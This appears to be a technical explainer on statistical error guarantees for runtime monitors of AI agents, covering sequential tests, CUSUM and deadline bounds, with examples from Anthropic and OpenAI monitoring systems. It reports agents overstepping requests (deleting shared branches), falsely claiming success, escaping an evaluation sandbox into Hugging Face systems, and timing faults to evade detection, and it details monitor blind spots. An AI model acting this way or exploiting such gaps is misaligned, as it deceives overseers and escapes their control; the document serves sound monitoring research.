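# Guaranteed error rates for monitors that see only part of an AI agent's behaviour

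## What a monitor sees and the two errors it can make

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. At each step, it calls a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, and reads the result before choosing its next action. A runtime monitor is a separate program that receives information about these steps as they happen and raises an alarm when the information suggests something is going wrong. The monitor can err in two ways, by interrupting an agent that is working properly or by raising no alarm while an agent does damage.

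Since the work of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson in the 1930s, statisticians have designed tests to meet error rates chosen in advance. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed tests for data that arrive one observation at a time. An operator of AI agents would like a monitor with similar guarantees, for example one that interrupts at most 1% of sound runs and misses at most 10% of faulty ones. Such guarantees are hard to give because the monitor usually receives only part of what the agent does, and nobody has an exact probabilistic description of how a sound agent behaves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word "monitorability" for how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

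### One run of a coding agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a code base, and some are stored on the user's machine and others on a server that a team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the local copies. A run is everything from the request to the agent's last step. The fault is the behaviour that the monitor should flag, which here is the deletion.

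Other faults leave less evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the state of its environment shows that it failed. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, false success made up 3% of failures in one domain and 45–48% in others. A monitor that reads only the agent's closing message sees no sign of the failure, and language models acting as judges were poor at detecting it.

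Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code, its coding agent, is a classifier that allows or blocks a tool call before it executes. In August 2026 the company made this automatic mode the default on several plans. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, is that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many have stopped reading them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. In the branch example, it receives the request and the delete command, but not the list of branches the server returned in between.

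What a monitor receives at a step is its observation, and several things may be absent from it:

- Internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to each word. Only someone who runs the model can read them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places activation probes, which are lightweight classifiers of these numbers, first in the four automated layers that monitor the company's internal traffic.
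- Reasoning text, which a model writes before it acts. Anthropic withholds it from its classifier. OpenAI's second layer includes it, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.
- Tool results and the state of the environment. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, Anthropic's classifier cannot tell whether the identifier came from a query or from nowhere. OpenAI's fourth layer compares transcripts with network logs on sensitive workloads, as the trade outlet Diario TI, in *OpenAI*, reports.
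- Steps that nobody samples. Claude Code lets file reads, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without a classifier call. OpenAI forwards a random 5% of the activity that its probes leave unflagged.
- Earlier sessions and other agents. OpenAI's second layer examines recent conversation, and only the third can read an agent's history across context windows, the stretches of text a model can hold at once. In Claude Code a main agent may hand work to a subagent, whose transcript then shows the main agent's instruction in the place of the user's message, so that the work looks fully authorised. Anthropic added a check at the handover for that reason.

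A monitor can perform worse when it sees more. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from its classifier's input so that a persuasive rationalisation cannot sway it, and tool results because they can carry hostile instructions. When its engineers put both back, the classifier did worse on their test set of overeager actions. A version that saw only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

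### OpenAI's monitor for its customers

How far OpenAI's monitor covers a customer's agent depends on which programming interface the customer uses to access the models. OpenAI's developer page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misread its instructions where the stakes are high: moving or opening sensitive data, or making destructive changes. On the newer Responses interface, the system can stop a conversation if the request uses one of three mechanisms that let the system recognise a continued conversation (persisted reasoning, WebSockets, or OpenAI's own compaction of long contexts). Without any of them, the system still monitors the request and can send an alert, but it does not stop the conversation automatically. The system does not cover the older Chat Completions interface. OpenAI's help page *Why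 was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, written for users of the company's Astra models, lists only requests that use one of the three mechanisms as monitored.

According to the developer page, monitoring can miss issues and can flag legitimate activity, and a flag does not establish that the agent acted against instructions. Neither page gives a figure for either error. Because the review runs asynchronously alongside the agent, a harmful action may already have finished when the alarm comes, and OpenAI warns that stopping a request does not undo what the agent has already done.

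### Stopping rules, error rates and delay

To quantify the errors of such a system, we need to define exactly when it raises its alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple definition. At each step t, a verifier model uses the observations so far to compute a score s_t, its estimate of the probability that the run is sound. The monitor raises the alarm at the first step where s_t falls below a threshold λ. This is a stopping rule, meaning that it uses only past and present observations to decide when to raise the alarm. "Raise the alarm at the lowest score of the run" is not a stopping rule, because nobody knows which score is lowest until the run is over.

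The symbol τ denotes the step of the first alarm and is infinite if there is no alarm. The false-alarm rate is the probability that τ is finite in a fault-free run. The miss rate is the probability that a faulty run ends, or a stated deadline passes, without an alarm. If the fault begins at step ν and the alarm follows it, the detection delay is τ − ν. These definitions don't require the monitor to see everything the agent does. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, point out that their theory of monitors still holds when partial observations replace full states. The monitor then relies on partial observations, but the miss rate still covers all faulty runs, including those that look normal in these observations.

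Raising λ makes the monitor flag actions more readily, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Anthropic's figures for a two-stage system show this trade-off. The fast first filter blocked 8.5% of benign tool calls and let through 6.6% of the overeager actions collected from real sessions. After a slower second stage re-examined whatever the filter flagged, the full system blocked 0.4% of benign calls and let through 17% of overeager actions. The 17% is much less precise than the 0.4%, because it comes from 52 overeager actions and the 0.4% comes from 10,000 benign calls.

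Delay matters as much as misses when damage happens quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors active in those evaluations. When it later replayed the recorded behaviour through its current monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the point in the recording when the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this reconstruction is OpenAI's own and that no independent validation has been published.

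### How evidence adds up

Suppose a monitor records only whether each step contains a destructive command, and that 1% of steps do in normal runs and 10% in faulty runs. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability in a faulty run divided by its probability in a normal run. A step with a destructive command has a ratio of 0.10/0.01 = 10, and a step without one has a ratio of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. If two of ten steps contain destructive commands, multiplying the ratios gives 10² × 0.91⁸, or roughly 47, so the record is about 47 times as probable in a faulty run as in a normal one. Wald's sequential probability ratio test updates this product after each step and stops when it crosses one of two limits.

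The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how fast such evidence grows. It is the average natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio per observation when the agent is faulty. Here it equals 0.10 × ln 10 + 0.90 × ln 0.91, or about 0.14 per step. A ratio of 100 has a natural logarithm of 4.6, so reaching it takes about 32 steps on average. If faulty and sound runs contained destructive commands equally often, the divergence would be zero and watching for longer would not help to tell them apart.

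Multiplying ratios step by step assumes that, within each kind of run, one observation doesn't change the probabilities of the next. Agents often violate this assumption. For example, an agent whose delete command fails will often issue it again in both sound and faulty runs, so the repeat has a ratio near 1. A monitor that multiplies by 10 again for the repeat overstates its evidence about tenfold.

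Exchangeability is a weaker condition, and it usually concerns whole runs. Runs are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint probability unchanged. Suppose we pick a code repository at random, then draw ten runs from it at random. These runs are exchangeable because every order is equally probable, but they are not independent. If the first run goes badly, the repository is more likely to be messy, and later runs are more likely to go badly too. Five runs from before a model update followed by five from after it are generally not exchangeable, because a run's position in the sequence indicates which version of the model produced it.

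### The unit of a false alarm

Anthropic's 0.4% is a rate per tool call, but a user experiences whole runs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how to convert between the two. If a run has n independent opportunities for a false alarm, each with probability p, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 5% rate per opportunity therefore becomes 40% over ten. If nothing is assumed about how the alarms depend on each other, the rate per run lies between p and the smaller of n × p and 1. It is p when the alarms always occur together, and n × p when no two ever occur in the same run.

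If false alarms at different steps are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step triggers an alarm in 70% of sound runs of 120 steps. Keeping the rate at 1% per run requires about 0.008% per step, or roughly one in 12,000. Dividing 1% by 120 gives almost the same figure and keeps the per-run rate at or below 1% under any kind of dependence, though it is stricter than necessary if false alarms tend to cluster in the same runs. At a rate of 0.4% per call, 120 independent calls would produce at least one wrongful block in 38% of sound runs.

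When an agent has no natural last step, engineers often state the average run length to false alarm, which is the mean number of fault-free steps before the monitor raises an alarm. If each step independently has a 0.008% chance of a false alarm, this average is about 12,000 steps. Because it is a mean, a monitor can meet it and still raise a sizeable share of its false alarms early.

### Four kinds of guarantee

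"A false-alarm rate of at most 1%" can mean several things. If an operator sets the monitor's threshold using calibration runs, which are labelled runs set aside for this purpose, a different sample of runs would have given a different threshold. One kind of guarantee limits the average false-alarm rate over all such samples. If half of the possible calibration sets led to a monitor with a rate of 0.2% and the other half to one with 1.8%, the average would be 1% and the guarantee would hold, but half of operators would be running a monitor that exceeds the 1% limit.

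A guarantee with high probability over calibration sets rules that out. The rate stays below the limit for all but a small fraction δ of draws, for instance 5%. Schirmer and colleagues describe both forms of guarantee and note that the stronger one requires a more cautious threshold and typically more calibration runs. The high-probability bound on a threshold that Gao uses also requires the runs to be independent, not just exchangeable. *Learn then Bet* (2026) proves high-probability bounds for both errors of a coding-agent monitor. The monitor's false-positive rate was 13.64% in a test on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs to repair, so a guaranteed rate is not necessarily low.

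An anytime-valid guarantee lets the operator check after each step and stop whenever the evidence looks decisive. Kurečka and colleagues define it as a bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which must be at most α over a run of any length, under every process that fits the monitor's model of normal behaviour. A threshold set on whole calibration runs also covers every step, but only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, including in length. The anytime-valid bound depends instead on the model of normal behaviour being right. Anytime validity is also useful for audits that span many runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proves it for an audit of one frozen agent on independently drawn tasks, and excludes updated agents and clustered tasks.

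Asymptotic guarantees describe the limit of long observation. Kurečka and colleagues show that their monitor's detection time is asymptotically optimal within a class of simple monitors, which means that as evidence accumulates, it detects a mismatch about as quickly as the best monitor in the class. This result does not set a step by which the monitor must raise an alarm, and a run of 120 steps may end before the limit is a useful guide. The same monitor can therefore have an anytime-valid bound on false alarms but only an asymptotic guarantee on detection.

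### When faults are rare

Even if a monitor's guaranteed error rates hold exactly, the share of its alarms that are real also depends on how common faults are. Suppose one run in 10,000 is faulty, the false-alarm rate is 1% per run and the miss rate is 10%. Among a million runs, 100 are faulty and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also raises an alarm on 9,999 of the 999,900 sound runs, so only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, which is less than 1%. An alarm is still informative, because it multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.90/0.01 = 90, but those odds start at about 1 to 10,000. For half the alarms to be real at the same miss rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% per run. For runs of 120 steps, that is less than one false alarm per million steps.

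The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. In Claude Code, a blocked call goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent usually finds another path, so a false alarm leads to one retry. Anthropic halts the agent only after three denials in a row or twenty in total. OpenAI's programming interface offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so each of the 9,999 false alarms would end a legitimate task.

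## Stopping rules when normal and faulty behaviour are known

This section assumes that the designer of a monitor knows exactly how probable each observation is in a sound run and in a faulty one. Nobody knows this about a real AI agent, but statisticians have solved much of the idealised problem. Their solutions show how low error rates and delays can go when what the monitor can observe is fixed. A monitor that must learn either distribution from data cannot do better than the best rule based on both exact distributions.

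Suppose a monitor sees one warning flag per step, perhaps from a filter for risky commands. The flag goes up with probability 0.05 at a normal step and 0.20 at a faulty one, and one step's flag does not change the probabilities for the next. The operator wants a false-alarm rate α of at most 1% and a miss rate β of at most 10%. The number of steps the monitor needs depends heavily on whether a faulty run is faulty from its first step or becomes faulty partway through.

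### Wald's test for a whole run

If the run is either normal throughout or faulty throughout, the monitor can use Wald's sequential probability ratio test. It keeps the likelihood ratio Λ of all the observations so far. A raised flag multiplies Λ by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and a quiet step multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The test raises the alarm when Λ reaches an upper threshold A, clears the run when Λ falls to a lower threshold B, and otherwise waits for the next step. Wald proposed the thresholds

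A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

In the example, A is 90 and B is about 0.101, with natural logarithms of 4.50 and −2.29. On this scale, each flag adds 1.39 and each quiet step subtracts 0.17, so four flags within the first ten steps trigger the alarm, and fourteen quiet steps at the start clear the run.

The thresholds come from a short argument that statisticians call a change of measure. Consider any record of flags that ends in an alarm. Its likelihood ratio is at least A, so the record is at least A times as probable in a faulty run as in a normal one. Adding up all such records gives the same relation between the totals: the probability of an alarm in a normal run is at most 1/A times the probability of an alarm in a faulty run. Write α′ and β′ for the error rates that the test actually has. Then

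α′ ≤ (1 − β′)/A.

Records that end with the run cleared have a ratio of at most B, and the same reasoning gives

β′ ≤ B(1 − α′).

If Λ always landed exactly on a threshold, both relations would be equalities, and solving them for A and B would give Wald's formulas. In practice Λ jumps past. If the first four steps all bring flags, the fourth takes it from 64 to 256, well beyond 90. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, set out what the formulas still guarantee despite this overshoot:

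- α′ ≤ α/(1 − β), which is 1.11% in the example;
- β′ ≤ β/(1 − α), which is 10.1%;
- α′ + β′ ≤ α + β, so at most one of the two rates can exceed its target.

Wald's thresholds therefore don't strictly guarantee 1% and 10%, although statistical software often applies them as if they did. Setting A = 1/α = 100 and B = β = 0.1 guarantees both targets. The change is tiny here because both targets are small, and it adds well under one step on average.

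### How long the test takes

Wald also found a simple way to estimate the length of the test. The mean log likelihood ratio when the test stops equals the mean change per step times the mean number of steps. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) states this as Wald's identity, which requires independent, identically distributed steps and a finite mean number of steps.

In a faulty run, the log ratio rises on average by 0.20 × 1.39 − 0.80 × 0.17, or about 0.140, per step, which is the KL divergence. If we ignore overshoot, it ends at 4.50 with probability 0.9 and at −2.29 with probability 0.1, for a mean of 3.82. Dividing this by 0.140 gives an average of about 27 steps. In a normal run, the log ratio falls on average by about 0.094 per step and ends at a mean of −2.22, which takes about 24 steps on average.

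Summing over all possible sequences of flags shows that, with Wald's thresholds, the test actually has a false-alarm rate of about 0.65%, a miss rate of about 9.1%, and a mean length of 31 steps in faulty runs and 25 in normal ones. The test happens to meet both targets in this example. Overshoot pushes the error rates below what the operator required, but the test then takes about four steps longer in a faulty run.

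Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that any other sequential test whose false-alarm and miss rates are no higher than those of Wald's test takes at least as long on average, in both normal and faulty runs. The theorem assumes independent, identically distributed observations, two fully specified distributions and no limit on the test's length. It compares tests at the error rates that Wald's test actually achieves, here 0.65% and 9.1%, so a test that used the full allowance of 1% and 10% could be shorter.

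Fischer and Ramdas recover some of that waste. Suppose a monitor has an upper threshold of 100 and Λ stands at 64. A flag would take Λ to 256, but 100 is enough for an alarm, so the monitor can cap Λ at 100. The cap lowers the mean of the next multiplier in a normal run from 1 to about 0.88. The false-alarm guarantee allows a mean of up to 1, so the monitor can multiply the likelihood ratio of a quiet step by 1.15, and Λ then drops to 62 instead of 54. Fischer and Ramdas prove that this adjustment never delays an alarm in a one-sided test. For the two-sided test, their version guarantees both error rates and needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate thresholds in all of their simulations.

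Declaring a run sound before it ends is rarely useful, so a monitor can drop the lower threshold and keep watching. This gives a one-sided test with β set to zero. The change-of-measure argument still bounds the false-alarm rate by 1/A, so a threshold of 100 guarantees a rate of at most 1%. In a faulty run the log ratio drifts upwards and eventually crosses any threshold, so the monitor never misses a fault if the run has no time limit. Ignoring overshoot, the mean wait is the log of the threshold divided by the mean drift per step, which is 4.61/0.140, or 33 steps.

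### When the run ends before the test

Wald's bound on the miss rate covers only faulty runs that the test wrongly clears. This is enough when the test can continue until it reaches a decision, which it does with probability one. But an agent's run ends when its task is done, even if the test is still undecided. An operator would also count a faulty run that ends this way as a miss.

The table gives the outcome of the test in the example, with Wald's thresholds, for runs of three lengths.

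| Run ends after | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs still undecided | Normal runs with an alarm | Normal runs still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 33.9% | 61.7% | 0.26% | 51.0% |
| 50 steps | 76.2% | 15.3% | 0.55% | 6.1% |
| 120 steps | 90.5% | 0.4% | 0.65% | 0.2% |

Ending a run early can only remove alarms, so the bound on false alarms holds at any run length, but the bound on misses holds only if runs are long enough. In runs of 20 steps, the monitor misses 66% of faults, against a target of 10%. Runs have to last a little over 100 steps for this test to meet the target, even though it takes 31 steps on average to decide, because some runs take far longer.

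The operator could count undecided runs as alarms. In runs of 20 steps, the test would then miss only 4% of faults but stop 51% of normal runs. Other thresholds would reduce one type of error while increasing the other. They cannot remove both, because 20 flags give limited information about whether the run was normal or faulty.

### A fault that begins partway

Many agents work normally for a while and then go wrong. The coding agent that deleted branches on a shared server had first listed them, which was harmless. Wald's test handles such a fault badly, because the normal steps before the fault count as evidence against it. In the one-sided version, 60 normal steps lower the log ratio by about 5.6 on average. If a fault starts at that point, the ratio needs about 40 more steps just to return to its starting value. By then, the two-sided version has usually long since declared the run normal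 and stopped.

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy, the cumulative sum or CUSUM rule. It adds up log likelihood ratios as before but never lets the total fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log Lₙ), with W₀ = 0.

Here Lₙ is the likelihood ratio of the observation at step n, and the monitor raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold. Normal steps lower W towards zero, where it stays until flags raise it again, so a later fault does not have to outweigh the evidence from a long normal period before it. At any step, W is also the log likelihood ratio for the fault starting point that best fits the observations, or zero if no starting point fits them better than normal behaviour does.

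The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the evidence for all the possible starting points instead of picking the best one:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁)Lₙ, with R₀ = 0.

The 1 accounts for the possibility that the fault begins at the current step. In the example, a quiet first step gives R = 0.84, and a flag at the second step raises R to (1 + 0.84) × 4, or about 7.4.

This form makes false alarms easy to control. At a normal step, Lₙ has a mean of 1, so each step raises the mean of R by exactly 1. The mean of R at a false alarm therefore equals the mean number of steps until then. If the monitor alarms only when R reaches 12,000, the average run length to false alarm is at least 12,000 steps. The same threshold works for CUSUM, with W at log 12,000 = 9.39, because the evidence for the best starting point cannot exceed the sum over all starting points. An average of 12,000 steps again corresponds to a false-alarm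 rate of about 1% per run of 120 steps, if false alarms arrive at a constant rate.

### How quickly any rule can detect the fault

The mean delay depends on when the fault starts and on what the monitor has seen before then, so when the start is unknown there is no single mean delay to minimise. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a rule by its worst case. Each possible start ν, combined with each possible history of observations before ν, gives a mean delay from ν to the alarm, and Lorden's criterion is the largest of these means. The aim is to minimise this criterion while keeping the average run length to false alarm at or above a chosen value γ.

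Lorden's measure makes more sense for an agent that can time its misbehaviour than for a fault that starts at random, where it may seem too pessimistic. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) derives the measure from a model in which the probability that the change begins at each step may depend on everything observed so far, in a way the designer does not know. An agent that waits until its record looks innocent fits that description. CUSUM handles such timing well because its total starts at zero and never falls below it. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that its worst mean delay is the mean delay for a fault that begins at the first step, and that the same holds for the Shiryaev–Roberts rule. A designer can therefore estimate the worst case for either rule by simulating faults that begin at the first step.

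For large γ, the smallest achievable delay is approximately

log γ / KL divergence.

With γ = 12,000 and a divergence of 0.140, the formula gives a delay of 9.39/0.140, or about 67 steps. The formula is asymptotic, meaning that its ratio to the best possible delay approaches 1 as γ grows, but at any particular γ the two can differ by some steps. It assumes that observations are independent, that their distributions before and after the fault starts are known, and that the fault lasts until the monitor detects it.

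Although the formula is approximate, it implies that the operator in the example may not detect late faults before the run ends. If runs last 120 steps, a fault that begins in the second half leaves at most 60 steps for detection, fewer than the mean delay. About half of the delay comes from not knowing when the fault starts. A one-sided Wald test with a threshold of 100 takes about 33 steps to detect a fault present from the beginning. Allowing for 120 possible starting points raises the threshold to 12,000, which adds (log 120)/0.140, or about 34 steps.

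Lorden showed that CUSUM attains the smallest delay in the limit. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for any finite γ. No other rule with the same average run length to false alarm has a smaller worst-case mean delay. Like the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, his result assumes that observations are independent, that they are identically distributed before the change and again after it, and that the designer knows both distributions. It concerns the mean delay and the mean time to false alarm, so it does not directly bound the probability of missing a fault before a deadline.

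Moshe Pollak proposed a milder criterion in 1985. It still uses the worst time for the fault to start, but it averages over the histories that have produced no alarm instead of using the worst one. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule's delay under this criterion stays within a constant of the best possible as γ grows. Giving R a well-chosen positive starting value shrinks the gap towards zero.

Exact solutions for finite γ were long known only in special cases. In the preprint *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, Tajer (2026) claims a general solution. Tajer describes a stopping rule by the probability, for each possible history, that it has not yet raised an alarm. Finding the longest average run length to false alarm for a fixed maximum delay r then becomes a linear optimisation problem. The answer is the smallest r for which this run length reaches the required γ.

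The near-optimal rules this method produces resemble Shiryaev–Roberts, except that the added 1 is replaced by an amount that changes from step to step, and the threshold generally changes too. For one model with two-valued observations, like the warning flag, Tajer proves that the optimal rule is strictly better than any Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a fixed threshold, whatever its starting value. So under Pollak's criterion, the classical rules can be slightly slower than necessary at the run lengths an operator would choose in practice.

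### Why a false alarm is certain in the long run

A rule with a finite average run length to false alarm will eventually raise a false alarm if it keeps running, because any positive chance of never raising one would make the average infinite. In the example, seven flags in a row take CUSUM from zero past 9.39. The probability that seven given normal steps are all flagged is below one in a billion, but an endless run will eventually include such a streak because it contains infinitely many stretches of seven steps.

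Huang and Veeravalli (2025) conclude in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* that a fixed threshold cannot keep the probability of a false alarm low over an arbitrarily long horizon. If false alarms occur at a constant rate, averaging one every 12,000 fault-free steps (γ = 12,000), the chance of at least one is about 63% after 12,000 such steps and 95% after 36,000. This hardly matters for a monitor that restarts with each short task, but an agent that works for weeks without a break would almost certainly trigger a false alarm.

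A long average time to a false alarm does not guarantee a low probability of one over a short window either. Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points*, warn that the average is a sensible measure only if the time to a false alarm has a roughly geometric distribution, as it would if each step carried the same small risk. Many rules approach this distribution as their thresholds rise. In an extreme case, a rule might raise the alarm at the first step half the time and otherwise wait until step 24,000. It would average about 12,000 steps to a false alarm but interrupt half of all short runs.

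### Detecting a fault before a deadline

Aircraft navigation systems face a problem much like that of an agent's operator. Their specifications fix a time within which a warning must come, a maximum probability of missing that time, and a maximum probability of a false alarm over a given period. Tartakovsky and colleagues turn requirements of this kind into a criterion with two parts:

- Wherever a window of m steps begins, the probability of a false alarm within it, given no alarm before, is at most α.
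- Among the rules that satisfy this limit, choose the one that maximises the probability of detecting a fault within M steps of its start, for the worst start and the worst history.

The miss rate at a deadline of M steps is one minus the second probability. If no run lasts longer than m steps, the limit on false alarms also covers a whole run, because the run fits within one such window. The miss rate and the false-alarm limit match an operator's two targets much better than a mean delay does.

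It is also much harder to optimise. For a fixed deadline longer than one step, Tartakovsky and colleagues describe finding the optimal rule as an open problem, even in the limit of very small α. They solve a variant in which the deadline is random and has a constant probability ρ of arriving at each step. The optimal rule is then a CUSUM rule that multiplies each likelihood ratio by 1 − ρ, which discounts evidence that builds up slowly. The proof assumes independent observations with known distributions and a technical condition on the likelihood ratio. If the ratio takes only a few values, as with a warning flag, a biased coin toss may also be needed to decide whether to stop when the statistic exactly equals the threshold.

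Their simulations show how much a tight deadline limits detection. The observations were random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and the fault raised their mean by 2. The fault lasted ten steps on average, and the limit on false alarms was 0.1% per window of 20 steps. In 61% of cases, the optimal rule detected the fault before it ended. When the fault raised the mean by only 1.2, the detection rate fell to 35%. These figures include many faults that lasted only a few steps, but the monitor had the advantage of knowing both distributions exactly.

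A simpler rule, the finite moving average, performed almost as well in several of the settings. It adds up the log likelihood ratios of the last L steps and raises the alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. It detected 50% of the larger shifts and 31% of the smaller ones. When Tartakovsky and colleagues fixed the duration of the fault and set L to match, it did better than the discounted CUSUM.

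For the warning flag, the moving average rule counts the flags in the last L steps. The designer must know that flags go up more often in a faulty run than in a normal one, but needs the exact frequency in a faulty run only to work out the miss rate.

The rule also has bounds that hold at finite lengths. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) proves that the false-alarm probability over m steps is at most 1 − (1 − q)^m, where q is the probability that a single full window of normal steps reaches the threshold. If the fault lasts at least as long as the window, the window will at some point contain only faulty observations, so the detection probability is at least the probability that a full window of faulty steps reaches the threshold.

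Suppose the operator in the example wants a fault detected within 40 steps. The monitor counts flags over the last 40 steps and raises the alarm at ten. A window of 40 normal steps contains ten or more flags with probability 0.002%, so the false-alarm rate over a 120-step run is at most 0.25%. A window of 40 faulty steps contains ten or more flags only 27% of the time, which is the detection rate this bound guarantees. Lowering the threshold to nine raises the guaranteed detection rate to 41%, but it also raises the bound on false alarms to 1.5%, above the target.

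To meet both targets with these bounds, the operator needs a much longer window. With a window of 105 steps and a threshold of sixteen flags, the false-alarm rate over 120 steps is at most 0.8%, and the monitor misses about 9% of the faults that last the full window. To last that long in a run of 120 steps, a fault must begin within the first 16 steps. The bounds are somewhat pessimistic, because the monitor may also raise the alarm before the window has filled with faulty steps. But they give explicit guarantees for both errors, which the theorems on mean delay do not.

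It is mostly unknown whether any rule is better than the moving average rule for a fixed deadline. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017), which applies the rule to satellite navigation, bounds the worst-case probabilities of a missed detection and of a false alarm over a given period. It does not show that the rule is optimal in general, and cites a proof of optimality only for a shift in the mean of normally distributed observations.

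### Guarantees over a finite run

An older approach, which Tze Leung Lai considered in 1998, changes only the false-alarm side of the problem. It minimises the worst-case mean delay while limiting the false-alarm probability over a window. As Huang and Veeravalli point out, the window's length depends on the chosen false-alarm level, and the window does not cover the whole horizon. Because the approach still uses a mean delay, it does not limit the share of faults that take too long to detect.

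Huang and Veeravalli limit the probabilities of both false alarms and late detection. In a run of T steps, the probability of a false alarm must be at most δF. The latency is the smallest number of steps d such that, for every fault that starts early enough to leave d steps in the run, the probability of a delay of d steps or more is at most δD. The goal is to minimise this latency. For an operator, δF is the false-alarm rate per run, and δD is the miss rate at a deadline of d steps.

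If the operator knows the number of steps T, a fixed CUSUM threshold can control false alarms. By the change-of-measure argument, the evidence counted from any given starting point has at most a 1/12,000 chance of ever reaching 12,000 under normal behaviour. A run of 120 steps has 120 starting points, so the probability of a false alarm during the run is at most 1%. Unlike the estimate from the average run length, this bound does not assume that false alarms arrive at a constant rate.

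Huang and Veeravalli assume that the monitor does not know T, as is usual for an agent whose task may take 20 steps or 2,000. They let the CUSUM threshold grow with the step number n:

log(ζ(r) × nʳ / δF),

where r is any number above 1 and ζ(r) is the sum of 1/jʳ over all positive whole numbers j. The growth shares out the false-alarm allowance among all starting points. A fault that seems to start at step j can cause a false alarm with probability at most δF/(ζ(r) × jʳ), and these probabilities add up to δF however long the run lasts. With r = 1.2 and δF = 1%, the threshold is about 9.1 at step 10 and 12.1 at step 120. An operator who knew T = 120 could have used 9.39 throughout, and by the end of the run the difference amounts to about 19 extra faulty steps.

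Huang and Veeravalli also prove that the latency of their rule grows in proportion to log T, and that no rule can do better than this rate of growth. Their lower bound is approximately

(log T + log(1/δF) + log(1 − δF − δD)) / K,

where K is the logarithm of the mean likelihood ratio in a faulty run. K is larger than the KL divergence, 0.39 against 0.14 in the example, so the bound is lower than a calculation with the divergence would suggest. With T = 120, δF = 1% and δD = 10%, it comes to about 24 steps, although the theorem establishes it only as T tends to infinity.

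Their upper bound holds at finite T, but for the same targets it is about 224 steps, so it guarantees nothing about misses in a run of 120 steps. The bound grows slowly with run length, which makes it useful for longer runs. At 1,000 steps it is about 250, so it covers every fault that begins in the first three quarters of the run.

The rule's true latency is below the upper bound. In simulations with runs of 5,000 to 100,000 steps, Huang and Veeravalli found that the latency grew in line with log T, as the theory predicts, and that the lower bound was loose. They suspect it is loose largely because it also applies to monitors that know T. For runs as short as most agent tasks, an operator who knows both distributions would do better to compute the miss rate directly, as in the table above, than to rely on either bound.

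## How unseen behaviour limits both error rates

A monitor's error rates depend on how much the observations from faulty runs differ from those from sound runs, whatever scoring method and threshold are used. If the two hardly differ, at least one error rate must be high, even with a better stopping rule.

### A floor under the sum of the errors

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of everything the monitor receives during a sound run, and P₁ the same for a faulty run. Whatever happens inside the monitor, it ends up raising the alarm on some set A of possible records and staying silent on the rest. Its false-alarm rate α is P₀(A) and its miss rate β is 1 − P₁(A), so

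α + β = 1 − (P₁(A) − P₀(A)).

The total variation distance between two distributions, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single set. The difference for A cannot exceed it, and therefore

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₀, P₁).

The inequality holds for every set A, so once the monitor has reached this lower bound, moving the threshold cannot reduce one error rate without increasing the other. The monitor reaches the bound by raising the alarm on exactly those records that are more probable in a faulty run than in a sound one.

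In the warning-flag example, the flag goes up at 5% of normal steps and 20% of faulty ones. The distance for a single step is therefore 0.15, so the two error rates add up to at least 85%. Over 12 steps, the distance grows to 0.61 and the minimum total falls to 39%. A monitor that raises the alarm at two or more flags achieves this minimum, with a false-alarm rate of 11.8% and a miss rate of 27.5%.

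If the monitor sees the same thing in sound and faulty runs, the distance is zero and the errors add up to at least 100%. The monitor can then do no better than interrupt runs at random. If it interrupts 1% of them, for example, it misses 99% of the faults. Something close to this can happen in a cybersecurity exercise. An agent that attacks its assigned machines and an agent that has strayed to someone else's may issue the same scans and exploits. A monitor that reads the commands but has no record of which targets are permitted has little information to distinguish the two agents.

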